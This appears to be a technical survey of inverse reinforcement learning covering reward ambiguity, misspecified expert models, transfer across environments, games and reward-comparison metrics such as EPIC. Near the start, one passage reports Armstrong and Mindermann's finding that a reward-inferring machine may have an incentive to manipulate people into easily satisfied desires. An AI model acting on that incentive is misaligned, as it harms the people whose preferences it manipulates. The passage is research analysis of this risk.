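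Alice's call fits both explanations, but the algorithms behind them differ. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Someone who could read her algorithm could tell which one she was using, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" did represent that. Establishing what the parts of a human brain represent is itself a hard problem. Watching her play other hands would normally settle the matter too, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we interpret those hands with the same normative assumptions.

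A third source of evidence is behaviour in tasks where the observer already knows the reward. Suppose the expert goes to B when the observer pays it to stay there, and to A when the observer pays it to stay there instead. If it cares only about the payment, this behaviour shows that it is neither anti-rational nor indifferent. The observer can then assume that it uses the same rule in tasks with unknown rewards. A rule that is rational in the paid tasks and anti-rational elsewhere would still fit, but simplicity now counts against it because its description must include the exception.

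Both assumptions can fail. The expert may also want to please the observer, or may take more care when money is at stake. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the decision rule and the reward in separate steps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that they found significant practical difficulties.

The choice of assumption matters most when a machine can influence the person it is learning from. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, the purchase could come from either a rational buyer who wants the product or a manipulated buyer who does not. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine maximising the expected inferred reward may have an incentive to manipulate people, even if it assigns a low probability to the rational explanation. This is because the machine can choose to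 instil a desire that is very easy to satisfy.

### Which wrong models are harmless

No expert model will describe a person exactly, so the practical question is how wrong a model can be before it misleads the observer. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper makes this precise. Let g be the rule the expert really uses and f the one the observer assumes. The true reward R∗ produces the policy g(R∗), and the observer settles on some reward R_h that would produce the same policy under the assumed rule:

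f(R_h) = g(R∗)

The model f is *robust* to this error if R_h is equivalent to R∗ for every possible true reward and every R_h that fits. (The definition also requires that f would give an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that it can explain every policy g produces.)

Skalse and Abate use two standards for when two rewards are equivalent. The looser one requires the rewards to have the same optimal policies in the given environment, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ by potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

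| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None; even a correct model leaves the ranking open |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any rule that gives every action some probability and the highest probability to exactly the optimal ones | A wrong β |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | A wrong λ |

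Suppose the observer assumes that the expert is perfectly optimal. Each pattern of optimal actions belongs to exactly one group of rewards with the same optimal policies, so if the expert shows any pattern other than the optimal one for its true reward, the observer infers the wrong group.

The Boltzmann-rational model is much more robust to errors about how the expert chooses actions. Even if the expert is careful in one state and careless in another, the observer will still recover the right optimal policies, as long as the expert takes the best actions most often. The inferred strengths of the expert's preferences may be wrong, so the observer may misrank the other policies.

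An entropy-regularised expert can violate even the looser guarantee. Suppose one action leads to C, where either choice earns 1, and another leads to D, where one choice earns 1.2 and the other earns −10. All choices then lead to the same place. The optimal plan is to go to D. With λ = 1, C is worth log(2e) = 1.69 to the entropy-regularised expert, because it can randomise there without losing reward, while D is worth only 1.20. With γ = 1/2, the expert goes to C 56% of the time. An observer who assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that C is the better destination.

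A wrong λ is harmless for a simple reason. If the expert has weight λ and the observer assumes λ′, the observer's compatible rewards are

r′(s,a) = λ′ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′) | s,a] + v(s)

for any function v. Choosing v = (λ′/λ)V_λ gives r′ = (λ′/λ)r, so the set contains a rescaled copy of the true reward, and everything else in it is a shaped version of that copy.

The scale does matter when someone compares the reward with another quantity, such as a bonus. An observer who assumes λ′ = 2 when λ = 1 may infer that remaining in B is worth 2 to the expert when it is worth 1. They would then wrongly predict that a bonus of 1.5 for remaining in A would not make A better than B.

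### How a wrong discount factor excludes the true reward

A wrong discount factor does not merely rescale the reward. Suppose the expert that gains 1 for remaining in B has γ = 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.9. The observer's compatible rewards depend on one unknown that matters, the difference d = v(B) − v(A). For the true reward to be among them, d would have to satisfy these conditions:

- Moving from A and staying in A truly earn the same, which requires 0.35 − 0.9d = 0, so d = 0.39.
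- Moving from B and staying in A truly earn the same, which requires −0.70 + d = 0, so d = 0.70.

No value of d satisfies both, so the true reward is not in the set. In this world, a wrong discount factor always excludes the true reward unless A and B are equally valuable to the expert.

When the model of the expert's decision rule is correct, the set of reward functions that explain the demonstrations includes the true reward, so a policy that does tolerably well under every reward in the set also does tolerably well under the true one. A wrong model can exclude the true reward from the set. The policy then loses that guarantee, and more demonstrations only locate the wrong set more precisely.

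A good fit does not show that the assumed discount factor is correct either, because for any assumed discount factor, some rewards fit the policy perfectly. As with experts who do not share a reward, data from a second environment can reveal the error only if no reward fits both policies under the assumed discount factor.

How far the inferred reward is from the truth depends on how the observer resolves the ambiguity. If the observer correctly assumes that "move" earns 0 in both states but uses the wrong discount factor, they infer rewards of 0.15 for staying in A and 0.85 for staying in B, instead of 0 and 1. This error is tolerable given how large the mistake about γ is.

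Without such an assumption, the error has no useful limit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why with three states. From s₀, the expert can go directly to s₂ or go there through s₁. Take any reward that fits the behaviour under the observer's assumed discount factor γ′. Add γ′x to the reward for going from s₀ to s₁, and subtract x from the reward for going from s₁ to s₂. This is potential shaping with Φ(s₁) = x, so the new reward fits equally well. At γ′, the value of going through s₁ changes by

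γ′x − γ′x = 0

But for the expert, whose discount factor is γ, it changes by

γ′x − γx = (γ′ − γ)x

If γ′ = 0.9 and γ = 0.89, then x = 1,000 makes the route through s₁ worth 10 more, and x = −1,000 makes it worth 10 less. The observer has no grounds for choosing between these rewards, yet the expert's best route can differ between them.

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what they had supposed in 2022. They use a reward distance that runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones, with 0.5 for rewards that are roughly unrelated. If the expert's actions have any effect on the next state, even a tiny error in the discount factor rules out any guarantee better than 0.5. Evaluating the reward at the assumed discount factor instead of the true one does not help, because the true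 rewards that could have produced the behaviour then disagree with one another, even though the observer's candidates agree.

The theorem describes the worst case, which requires extreme rewards when the error is small. If the rewards in the three-state example must lie between −1 and 1, x cannot exceed 2 in size, so an error of 0.01 shifts the comparison by at most 0.02 and could reverse only a weak preference.

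Assumptions that remove the ambiguity help more. Suppose the expert's reward depends only on the state, in an environment where this makes the reward unique up to a constant. Repeating the earlier calculation with the wrong discount factor gives, again up to a constant,

r′(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ/γ′)V_λ(s)

With γ = 0.89 and γ′ = 0.9, the error is about 1% of each state's value. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but they caution that the true reward has to satisfy the restriction.

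Skalse and Abate's longer 2024 paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification*, cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of human biases led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced those errors.

### Wrong transition laws and small errors in the policy

Skalse and Abate use successor redistribution to prove the same result for a wrong transition law. Their example is a grid whose edges wrap around. The observer believes that each action moves the expert exactly one square in the chosen direction. But the grid is slippery, and an expert that chooses "right" moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability.

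Two rewards that fit this description are:

| Direction of movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | −3 |
| Up-right or down-right | 0 | 3 |
| Left | −3 | 3 |
| Up-left or down-left | 0 | −3 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, both rewards give an average of 1 for choosing "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" or "down", so they lead to the same behaviour. On the grid the observer assumes, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

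Again, the smaller the observer's error, the more extreme the rewards must be to produce the same discrepancy. Suppose an action leads to each of two states with probability 0.50, but the observer believes the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. Two reward functions with the same true average can differ by 1 in the observer's calculation only if they differ by about 50 in each state.

Even when the decision rule, discount factor and transition law are correct, a small error in the estimated policy can reverse the inferred preferences. An entropy-regularised expert that receives a reward of 0.01 in B behaves almost identically to one that receives −0.01 there, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any model where the policy varies continuously with the reward, a small error in the policy does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward.

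Requiring the reward to have some minimum size doesn't solve this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping. But the result is less alarming than the one for discount factors, because it concerns nearly indifferent experts, who lose little true reward when a very weak preference is reversed. Skalse and Abate's distance doesn't depend on the strength of the preference, so even this reversal gives the largest possible error.

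### Experts who do not discount exponentially

All three standard models multiply the weight of a reward by γ for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research finding that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In one common form, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

Hyperbolic discounting can make an expert change its mind as a reward gets closer. Suppose k = 1 and the expert must choose between two routes. Route X leads to a reward of 10 after three steps. Route Y leads after two steps to a choice between taking 6 immediately and waiting one more step for 10.

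At the start, the expert prefers the 10, worth 10/4 = 2.5, to the 6, worth 6/3 = 2. But once it reaches the choice on route Y, the 6 is worth 6 and the 10 is worth only 10/2 = 5, so it takes the 6. An expert that foresees this chooses route X, where it cannot take the 6.

An exponential discounter would never strictly prefer route X, because route Y offers the same 10 at the same time plus another option. Skalse and Abate's 2022 theorem for the Boltzmann-rational model applies to every alternative decision rule. It implies that the model is robust to a hyperbolic expert only if the expert's most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones under the assumed γ. No γ meets this condition in the example, so the model is not robust here. Under the stricter standard, their theorems allow only a wrong β or λ, so neither softmax model is robust to a hyperbolic expert.

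If the reward can depend on every state and action, the observer can still explain the behaviour with exponential discounting by supposing that the expert enjoys route X or dislikes route Y. The observer would then predict that the expert will keep avoiding route Y if someone removes the 6 from it, but the expert would actually be indifferent between the routes, since both lead to 10 after three steps.

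Replacing γ with a hyperbolic curve would correct this mistake if the observer knew the curve. But estimates of how fast people discount vary widely, and the 2024 paper on sensitivity left open whether a hyperbolic model would be as sensitive to a wrong rate as an exponential one. The observer must also know whether the expert foresees its own change of mind. An expert that expects to wait for the 10 on route Y is indifferent between the routes at the start, so it may choose Y and then take the 6.

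## Which uses of a reward tolerate the ambiguity

Even an observer with the right expert model usually finds many compatible rewards. Whether that matters depends on what the reward is for. The random walker in the two-state world might have a constant reward or one that favours B. Someone who wants to reproduce its behaviour there can use either reward, but watching it doesn't help them learn which state it prefers.

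### Comparing a data source with a use

Skalse and colleagues, who represent a data source by a function f from rewards to data, represent a use in the same way. A function g maps each reward to the result someone wants from it, such as an optimal policy for a particular environment. A learning algorithm may return any reward that fits the data, which does no harm if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

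In other words, each group of rewards with the same data must lie inside a group with the same result.

For the random walker, f gives the policy of an entropy-regularised expert, and this policy is the same under both candidate rewards. If g gives the best policy for such an expert in the same world, the two rewards again produce the same policy. If g gives the difference in value between B and A, the two rewards produce 0 and 2, so the data cannot support this use.

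If two rewards produce the same data, anything calculated from that data is the same for both. For example, if two rewards have the same Q-function, any policy calculated from the Q-function is the same for both rewards.

### Redistribution and optimality-preserving changes

Besides potential shaping, two kinds of change to a reward can leave behaviour the same. Successor redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its average for each state and action:

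E[R₂(s,a,s′) | s,a] = E[R₁(s,a,s′) | s,a]

The two rewards for the slippery grid differ by a successor redistribution. Changing the reward for an impossible step is also a successor redistribution, because that step has probability zero in the average. In the original two-state world, where every move has a certain outcome, these changes are the only successor redistributions. For example, the reward for choosing "move" in B and landing in B could be a million without affecting anything, because that step never happens.

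An optimality-preserving transformation allows much more. It takes any function Ψ of the state and any reward R₂ that satisfies

E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′) | s,a] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under R₁. Ψ becomes the new optimal value function. Potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive number are all special cases.

This is nearly the formula for the rewards compatible with a perfectly optimal expert. The difference is that Skalse and colleagues assume the expert takes each optimal action some of the time, so an action it never takes must be strictly worse.

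Optimality-preserving transformations can change the ranking of suboptimal policies. With the original reward in the two-state world, an agent that starts in A earns nothing whether it stays there forever or shuttles between the states. If moving out of B earned 0.5, shuttling would be better than staying in A, and if it earned −0.5, shuttling would be worse. Going to B and staying there is the best policy in all three cases, so an optimal expert behaves the same way in each. Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

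### Learning from comparisons

People can also provide information about a reward by comparing two examples of behaviour and choosing the better one. A common model assumes that they sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when the difference is large. If the two examples have discounted total rewards G₁ and G₂, the model gives the probability of choosing the second as

exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

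Such comparisons can distinguish rewards that demonstrations cannot. Suppose someone who shares the random walker's reward compares staying in A forever with staying in B forever. With β = 1, they choose B half the time under the constant reward and 88% of the time under the reward that favours B. The walker's demonstrations don't show this difference because the walker never chooses whether to start in A or B. If every trajectory started in A, comparisons of whole trajectories could not separate the two rewards either, because shaping would change every total by the same amount.

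Comparisons of short fragments narrow down the reward even further. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. If a person prefers the step with probability p, its reward must be log(p/(1 − p))/β, which determines even the added constant. They acknowledge that this requires unlimited data, very flexible comparisons and exactly the right model of the person's mistakes. If all fragments had the same length, the constant would again be undetermined.

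A person who never made mistakes would reveal less. Suppose a safe action earns 2, a gamble earns 3 or 0.5 with equal probability, and nothing happens afterwards. The safe action is better because the gamble averages 1.75. If the larger prize were 5, the gamble would average 2.75 and be better. The outcomes have the same order in both cases, so a person who never made mistakes would compare them the same way. A person who made mistakes with β = 1 would choose the larger prize over the safe outcome 73% of the time if the prize were 3 and 95% of the time if it were 5.

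The next table covers uses in the same environment, with the same starting states and unlimited data. The observer knows β or λ where the model includes it.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal | Enough to find an optimal policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of a perfectly optimal expert that uses every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes | No |
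| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert | Potential shaping and successor redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Policy of an entropy-regularised expert | Potential shaping and successor redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with mistakes | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states; changes to unreachable steps | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons of fragments, with mistakes | Changes to impossible steps | Yes | Yes |
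| Comparisons of whole trajectories, without mistakes | At least those for comparisons with mistakes, and positive scaling | Not always | Not always |
| Comparisons of fragments, without mistakes | Changes to impossible steps and positive scaling; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always | Not always |

Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised experts leave the same ambiguity about the reward, so an observer can infer a reward from the first and use it to predict what the second would do in the same environment.

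The condition about starting states matters when the observer sees only trajectories. A perfectly optimal expert that starts in B stays there, so the observer never sees it act in A. The reward in A could be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make leaving B worthwhile. An agent that plans with such a reward will behave well from B but might stay in A forever if it starts there.

Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each can distinguish reward functions that the other cannot. For example, Q-values change under potential shaping but not under successor redistribution, while the total reward of a trajectory changes under redistribution among reachable steps but not under some potential shaping. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity within a single environment, and they suggest adding data from other environments.

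### When the environment changes

Suppose someone alters the two-state world so that "move" no longer leaves B. Both actions in B now keep the expert there, and everything else stays the same, including γ = 1/2 and λ = 1. The constant reward still predicts that the random walker chooses evenly in B. The reward that favours B gives 1.307 for "move" and 0.307 for "stay". In the original world, "move" led to a less valuable state, which cancelled its higher immediate reward. Both actions now lead to the same state, so the expert chooses "move" with probability

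exp(1.307) / [exp(1.307) + exp(0.307)] = 0.731

The predictions for A change too. B is now worth more under the second reward, so the expert moves there from A with probability 0.60, compared with 0.50 under the constant reward.

These are only two of the possible predictions. With v(A) = 0, the compatible reward for "move" in B exceeds the one for "stay" by v(B)/2. The predicted probability of "move" is therefore

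1 / [1 + exp(−v(B)/2)]

Since v(B) can be any number, this probability can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. Even an observer who knows the walker's policy in the original world perfectly can infer nothing from it about what the walker will do in B after the change.

That calculation uses a reward that depends only on the state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, potential shaping is still harmless because its terms cancel in the new world too. But successor redistribution can assign any reward to choosing "move" in B and landing in B, because that step was impossible before the change. Even unlimited comparisons of fragments from the original world would not determine this reward, since none of them could include that step.

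Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any choice of average rewards in the new environment for the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities change, some successor redistribution of the true reward has exactly those averages. For each pair, the rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two linear equations, one for the average under the old probabilities and one for the average under the new ones. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are linearly independent.

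The theorem covers all data that can be calculated from a Q-function, including the policies of the three standard experts. As with a wrong transition law, a small change in the probabilities can produce a large error only if the rewards are extreme. Redistribution is impossible if the reward must depend only on the state and action, but the example in B shows that potential shaping can still cause the same problem.

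Fu, Luo and Levine tested transfer in their 2018 work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In one task, a simulated point mass had to reach a goal in a maze whose barrier moved between training and testing. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. They used the learned reward to train a new policy in each altered environment. State-only rewards worked in both tasks, while rewards that could also depend on the action did not. This fits the theory, but both tasks suited state-only rewards because their goals mostly concerned where the agent was or how it moved.

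### How similar two environments are

Few changes are as unhelpful as the one in B, so it is useful to know which environments a reward will transfer to. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if planning with it in any of them loses at most ε under the expert's true reward. The loss includes the entropy bonus.

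They show that being able to identify the reward in theory is not enough when data are limited. Their example has two states, which we can again call A and B, and two actions. The expert gains 1 for each step that begins in B, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The observer sees it in two environments:

- In one, the next state is A with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does.
- In the other, the next state is A with probability 0.25, except that one action in A raises this probability by a small amount β.

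For any β above zero, knowing both policies exactly determines the reward up to a constant. But if β = 0.01, the expert takes the special action 49.8% of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward would take it 50.2% of the time. After 10,000 observations in A, the standard error of the estimated frequency is 0.5 percentage points, so the observer could easily infer the opposite reward.

In the new environment, one action in A keeps the expert there, the other leads to B, and nothing leads out of B. (Under the paper's formula, the expert can leave B instead, but the reported loss matches this version.) An expert that starts in A can expect a total of 15.5, including the bonus, if it plans with the true reward, but only 5.9 if it plans with the opposite reward, because it then avoids B. Averaged over both starting states, the loss is 4.81.

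Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two environments differ, using the reward changes that each one hides. In the two-state world, list the rewards in the order "stay" in A, "move" in A, "stay" in B, "move" in B. Leaving out constants, each version of the world hides changes along a single direction:

| Version of the two-state world | Hidden direction | Angle from the original |
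|---|---|---|
| Original | (−1, −3, 1, 3) | 0° |
| "Move" no longer leaves B | (−1, −5, 3, 3) | 19° |
| "Stay" and "move" swap effects | (−3, −1, 3, 1) | 53° |

Larger environments have several such angles, called principal angles. The smallest is always zero because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change an expert's policy in any environment. The second smallest is above zero exactly when the two experts' policies identify the reward up to a constant.

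When an observer finds a reward under which two experts are both nearly optimal, the upper bound on the loss from using it in any other environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), where θ is the second angle between the experts' environments. A larger angle therefore gives a tighter bound. Other things equal, observing the original world and the swapped one gives a bound about seven times tighter than observing the original and the one where "move" no longer leaves B. With only one expert, the bound on the loss in a new environment eventually stops shrinking as data accumulate. The remaining bound is proportional to sin²θ, where θ is now the largest angle between the old environment and the new one, so it grows as the two environments move further apart in angle.

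Both guarantees require an expert that gives every action a nonzero probability, and their constants can be very large. For an entropy-regularised expert with four actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards no larger than 1, the product of two factors in the two-expert limit is about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that they describe the worst case. The results are more useful for comparing environments than for deciding how much data to collect.

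Their experiments support the comparison. They observed one expert on a grid with wind blowing north and another on a grid with wind blowing east, and varied the chance of a gust from 1% to 100%. As the wind became stronger, the second angle between the two environments increased, and the recovered reward transferred better both to a grid with wind blowing south and to a windless grid where each action had the effect of a different one.

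### Transfer to unseen environments

An observer who can choose where to watch the expert can look for environments where the expert's behaviour gives new information about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing environments from a fixed list. In each round, the method estimates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would depend on the still-uncertain parts of the reward, and picks an environment where that dependence is greatest.

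The loss in a new environment provably has two parts. The first is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from reward changes that matter in the new environment but can't be detected in any of the environments used for demonstrations, so more demonstrations from those environments can't reduce it.

They tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each list had ten environments, and each method received 100 demonstrations. The scores below are the worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. On the "evenly different" lists, rewards transferred poorly between all pairs of environments. On the "unevenly different" lists, some pairs were much more alike than others.

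| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from actively chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward learned from each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned from one environment did worse than copying the expert's behaviour there. The usual argument for learning a reward, that it will transfer when a copied policy won't, held here only with data from several environments. Choosing those environments well cut the loss by about a third when some were more informative than others, but made little difference when all were about equally informative.

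In a test with random mazes, the method also often selected mazes that look useless because walls block every goal. An entropy-regularised expert in an open maze with no reachable goal wanders at random, which shows that it is indifferent between the squares it can reach. In a maze with a reachable goal, the observer would have to separate that indifference from the attraction of the goal.

### Predictions that survive

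Economists usually want to predict how people would respond to a specific change, such as a tax, and call this a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, point out that the data can determine a counterfactual without determining the rewards. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for this, both for behaviour and for welfare (how well off people would be).

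The random walker shows how much depends on the change. Each row of this table starts from the original two-state world and alters one thing:

| Change | Prediction | Constant reward | Reward that favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 for "stay" in B | Probability of "stay" in B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Remove "move" in B | Probability of "move" in A | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Halve the reward for "stay" in B | Probability of "stay" in B | 0.61 | 0.45 |
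| Make "move" in B stay in B | Probability of "move" in B | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The first two predictions agree because the changes preserve potential shaping. Adding a known payment to a shaped reward gives the same result as adding the payment to the true reward and then shaping it. Removing an action does not change the rewards or transitions of the other actions, so the shaping terms still cancel.

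Halving the reward for one action also halves the shaping term inside it, which then no longer cancels the others. Under the constant reward, "stay" in B has a reward of −0.693, so halving it makes staying more attractive. Under the other reward, "stay" in B has a reward of 0.307, so halving it makes staying less attractive. An analyst therefore could not predict whether a proportional subsidy would increase or decrease the behaviour it applies to, and would have to use a fixed amount instead.

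The ambiguity also leaves some welfare predictions unchanged. The payment for staying in B raises the value of being there by 1.08 under either reward, because shaping shifts the value before and after the payment by the same amount. The value itself remains unknown, since before the payment it was 0 under the constant reward and 2 under the other.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also find both identified and unidentified counterfactuals in two applied models, one of firms entering and leaving a market and one of agricultural land use. In a 2026 follow-up, *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues note that the data determine only a narrow set of counterfactuals exactly, and they study the range of outcomes that remains possible for the others. In the walker example, an analyst with reason to believe that B is worth between 0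 and 2 more than A could predict that the walker would choose "move" between 50% and 73% of the time once that action no longer leaves B.

### Rewards in games

Even if the transition law stays the same, an expert may act differently when other people do, if their actions affect its reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The leader knows its own reward but has to infer the follower's, and its estimate only has to be good enough to choose a policy that does nearly as well as the best one.

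They assume an entropy-regularised follower. If the leader takes action a with probability μ(a), the follower chooses action b with probability proportional to

exp( η Σₐ μ(a) r(a,b) )

where r is the follower's reward and η plays the part of 1/λ. The follower's choices therefore depend only on its average reward against the leader's current policy. As long as the leader keeps the same policy, any reward with the same averages produces the same behaviour.

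One of their applications is wildlife protection. Suppose a ranger patrols either the north or the south of a park, and a poacher decides where to hunt. One possible poacher avoids patrols, gaining 1 in the area without a patrol and losing 1 in the other. Another follows patrols, perhaps taking them as a sign of where the animals are, and has the opposite rewards. With η = 1, they respond as follows:

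| Ranger patrols the north | Evasive poacher goes north | Following poacher goes north |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 60% of the time | 40% | 60% |
| 100% of the time | 12% | 88% |

A ranger who always splits patrols evenly can't tell whether the poacher follows patrols or evades them, no matter how long the record is. If the ranger guesses that the poacher follows patrols, the best plan is to patrol the north every time, which should put the two in the same area 88% of the time. If the poacher is evasive, that plan puts them in the same area only 12% of the time, compared with 50% for the even split.

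Bergerault and colleagues prove that some games have this problem whatever fixed policy the leader uses. In those games, no algorithm that uses only the follower's responses to that policy can guarantee, with probability above 1/2, that the leader's loss will fall below a certain positive amount. That amount depends only on η, so more observations do not reduce it.

They address this by having the leader vary its policy, choosing policies that reveal the most about the follower's reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the leader's loss after K interactions is at most on the order of d/√K, ignoring logarithms. They also prove that in the hardest games no method can reduce the loss faster than 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many observations. In Villin and colleagues' setting, where the expert acts alone, halving the part of the loss that data can reduce takes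 only about twice as many observations.

The ranger in the park loses little by exploring. A ranger who patrols the north 60% of the time meets the evasive poacher 48% of the time instead of 50%, and a few hundred days of these patrols would distinguish the two poachers.

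## Evaluating a recovered reward

To test a method that infers rewards, researchers usually run it in a simulation where they know the true reward, then compare that reward with the inferred one. A good match in behaviour doesn't show which compatible reward the method found, because every compatible reward reproduces the expert's behaviour. Comparing the rewards number by number is also unreliable, since very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour and a small change in the numbers can reverse it.

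### Why the obvious checks fail

The most common check is to train a new policy on the recovered reward and measure how much true reward it collects. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. A recovered reward can pass this test by ranking the user's favourite state first, even if it swaps the second and third. If the favourite then becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the user's third choice instead of the second.

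The rollout method can also give a good reward a bad score, because training may fail. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) trained policies for a simulated navigation task on the true reward and on a shaped version of it. The two rewards have the same optimal policies, but the trained policies averaged 9.6 and 12.0 per episode, respectively. The gap reflects how easy each reward is to learn from.

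Some methods train an imitator alongside the reward, but the imitator's success does not show that the reward can train a new policy. Gleave and colleagues tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in a maze. The imitators scored −5.4 with a state-only reward and −5.1 with one that could depend on the action, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). New policies trained from scratch on the same two rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards seem to have been reasonable for the steps the imitators took, but not for the steps a new policy tries while learning.

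Comparing the numbers directly fails for a different reason. Here are two rewards for the two-state world, with γ = 1/2:

| Step | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | −1 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 1 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 2 |

The straight-line distance between the plain and shaped rewards is √(0 + 1 + 1 + 4) = √6, or about 2.4, which is more than twice the size of the plain reward. But the shaped reward only adds potential shaping to the plain one, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2, so the two rank all policies in the same order from any fixed starting state.

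Conversely, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for staying in A are only 0.02 apart, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

### Removing shaping and scale first

Gleave and colleagues' solution is to convert both rewards to a standard form that no longer contains any shaping, and to compare those. They call the result the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The standard form of a reward R is

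C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,U,Y) − R(s,U,Y) − γR(X,U,Y) ]

where U is a random action, and X and Y are random states drawn independently from the same distribution. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s,a,s′), but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average. The term for s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any added constant.

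The second step measures the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample of steps, called the coverage distribution:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones. Correlation does not depend on scale, so two rewards that differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor have distance 0.

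In the two-state world, the formula needs a reward for all eight combinations of state, action and next state, although four of them never occur. Suppose the plain reward gives 1 for choosing "stay" in A wherever that leads, and the shaped reward follows the shaping formula for all eight. With uniform distributions, the plain reward averages 1/2 for steps that leave A, 0 for steps that leave B, and 1/4 overall. Staying in A then has the standardised reward

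1 + ½ × ½ − ½ − ½ × ¼ = 0.625

Under the shaped reward, the three averages are 0, 1.5 and 0.75, which gives

1 + ½ × 0 − 0 − ½ × 0.75 = 0.625

The other steps agree too, so the EPIC distance is 0. For the rewards of 0.01 and −0.01, it is 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret. If an agent follows the best policy for R₂ when the true reward is R₁, it loses at most

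16K‖R₁‖ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R₁‖ is the size of the true reward, and K measures how much more often the optimal policies for the two rewards take some step than the coverage distribution includes it. The bound holds under any transition law, as long as the coverage distribution includes the steps those policies take there.

The constants are large, however. With uniform coverage, K can be as high as the number of combinations of state, action and next state. That makes the multiplier 16 × 8 × 2 = 256 in the two-state world. No policy there can lose more than 2 under the plain reward, so the bound rules nothing out until the distance falls to around 0.01. With 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, the multiplier is about 1.3 million. The theorem shows that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it is of little use at a distance of 0.1.

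In practice, larger distances can still be informative. Gleave and colleagues measured the distance from the true reward to several others in the maze, using steps from an agent that moves at random. They then trained policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved:

| Reward | EPIC distance | Score, original maze | Score, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
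| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial method, state-only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
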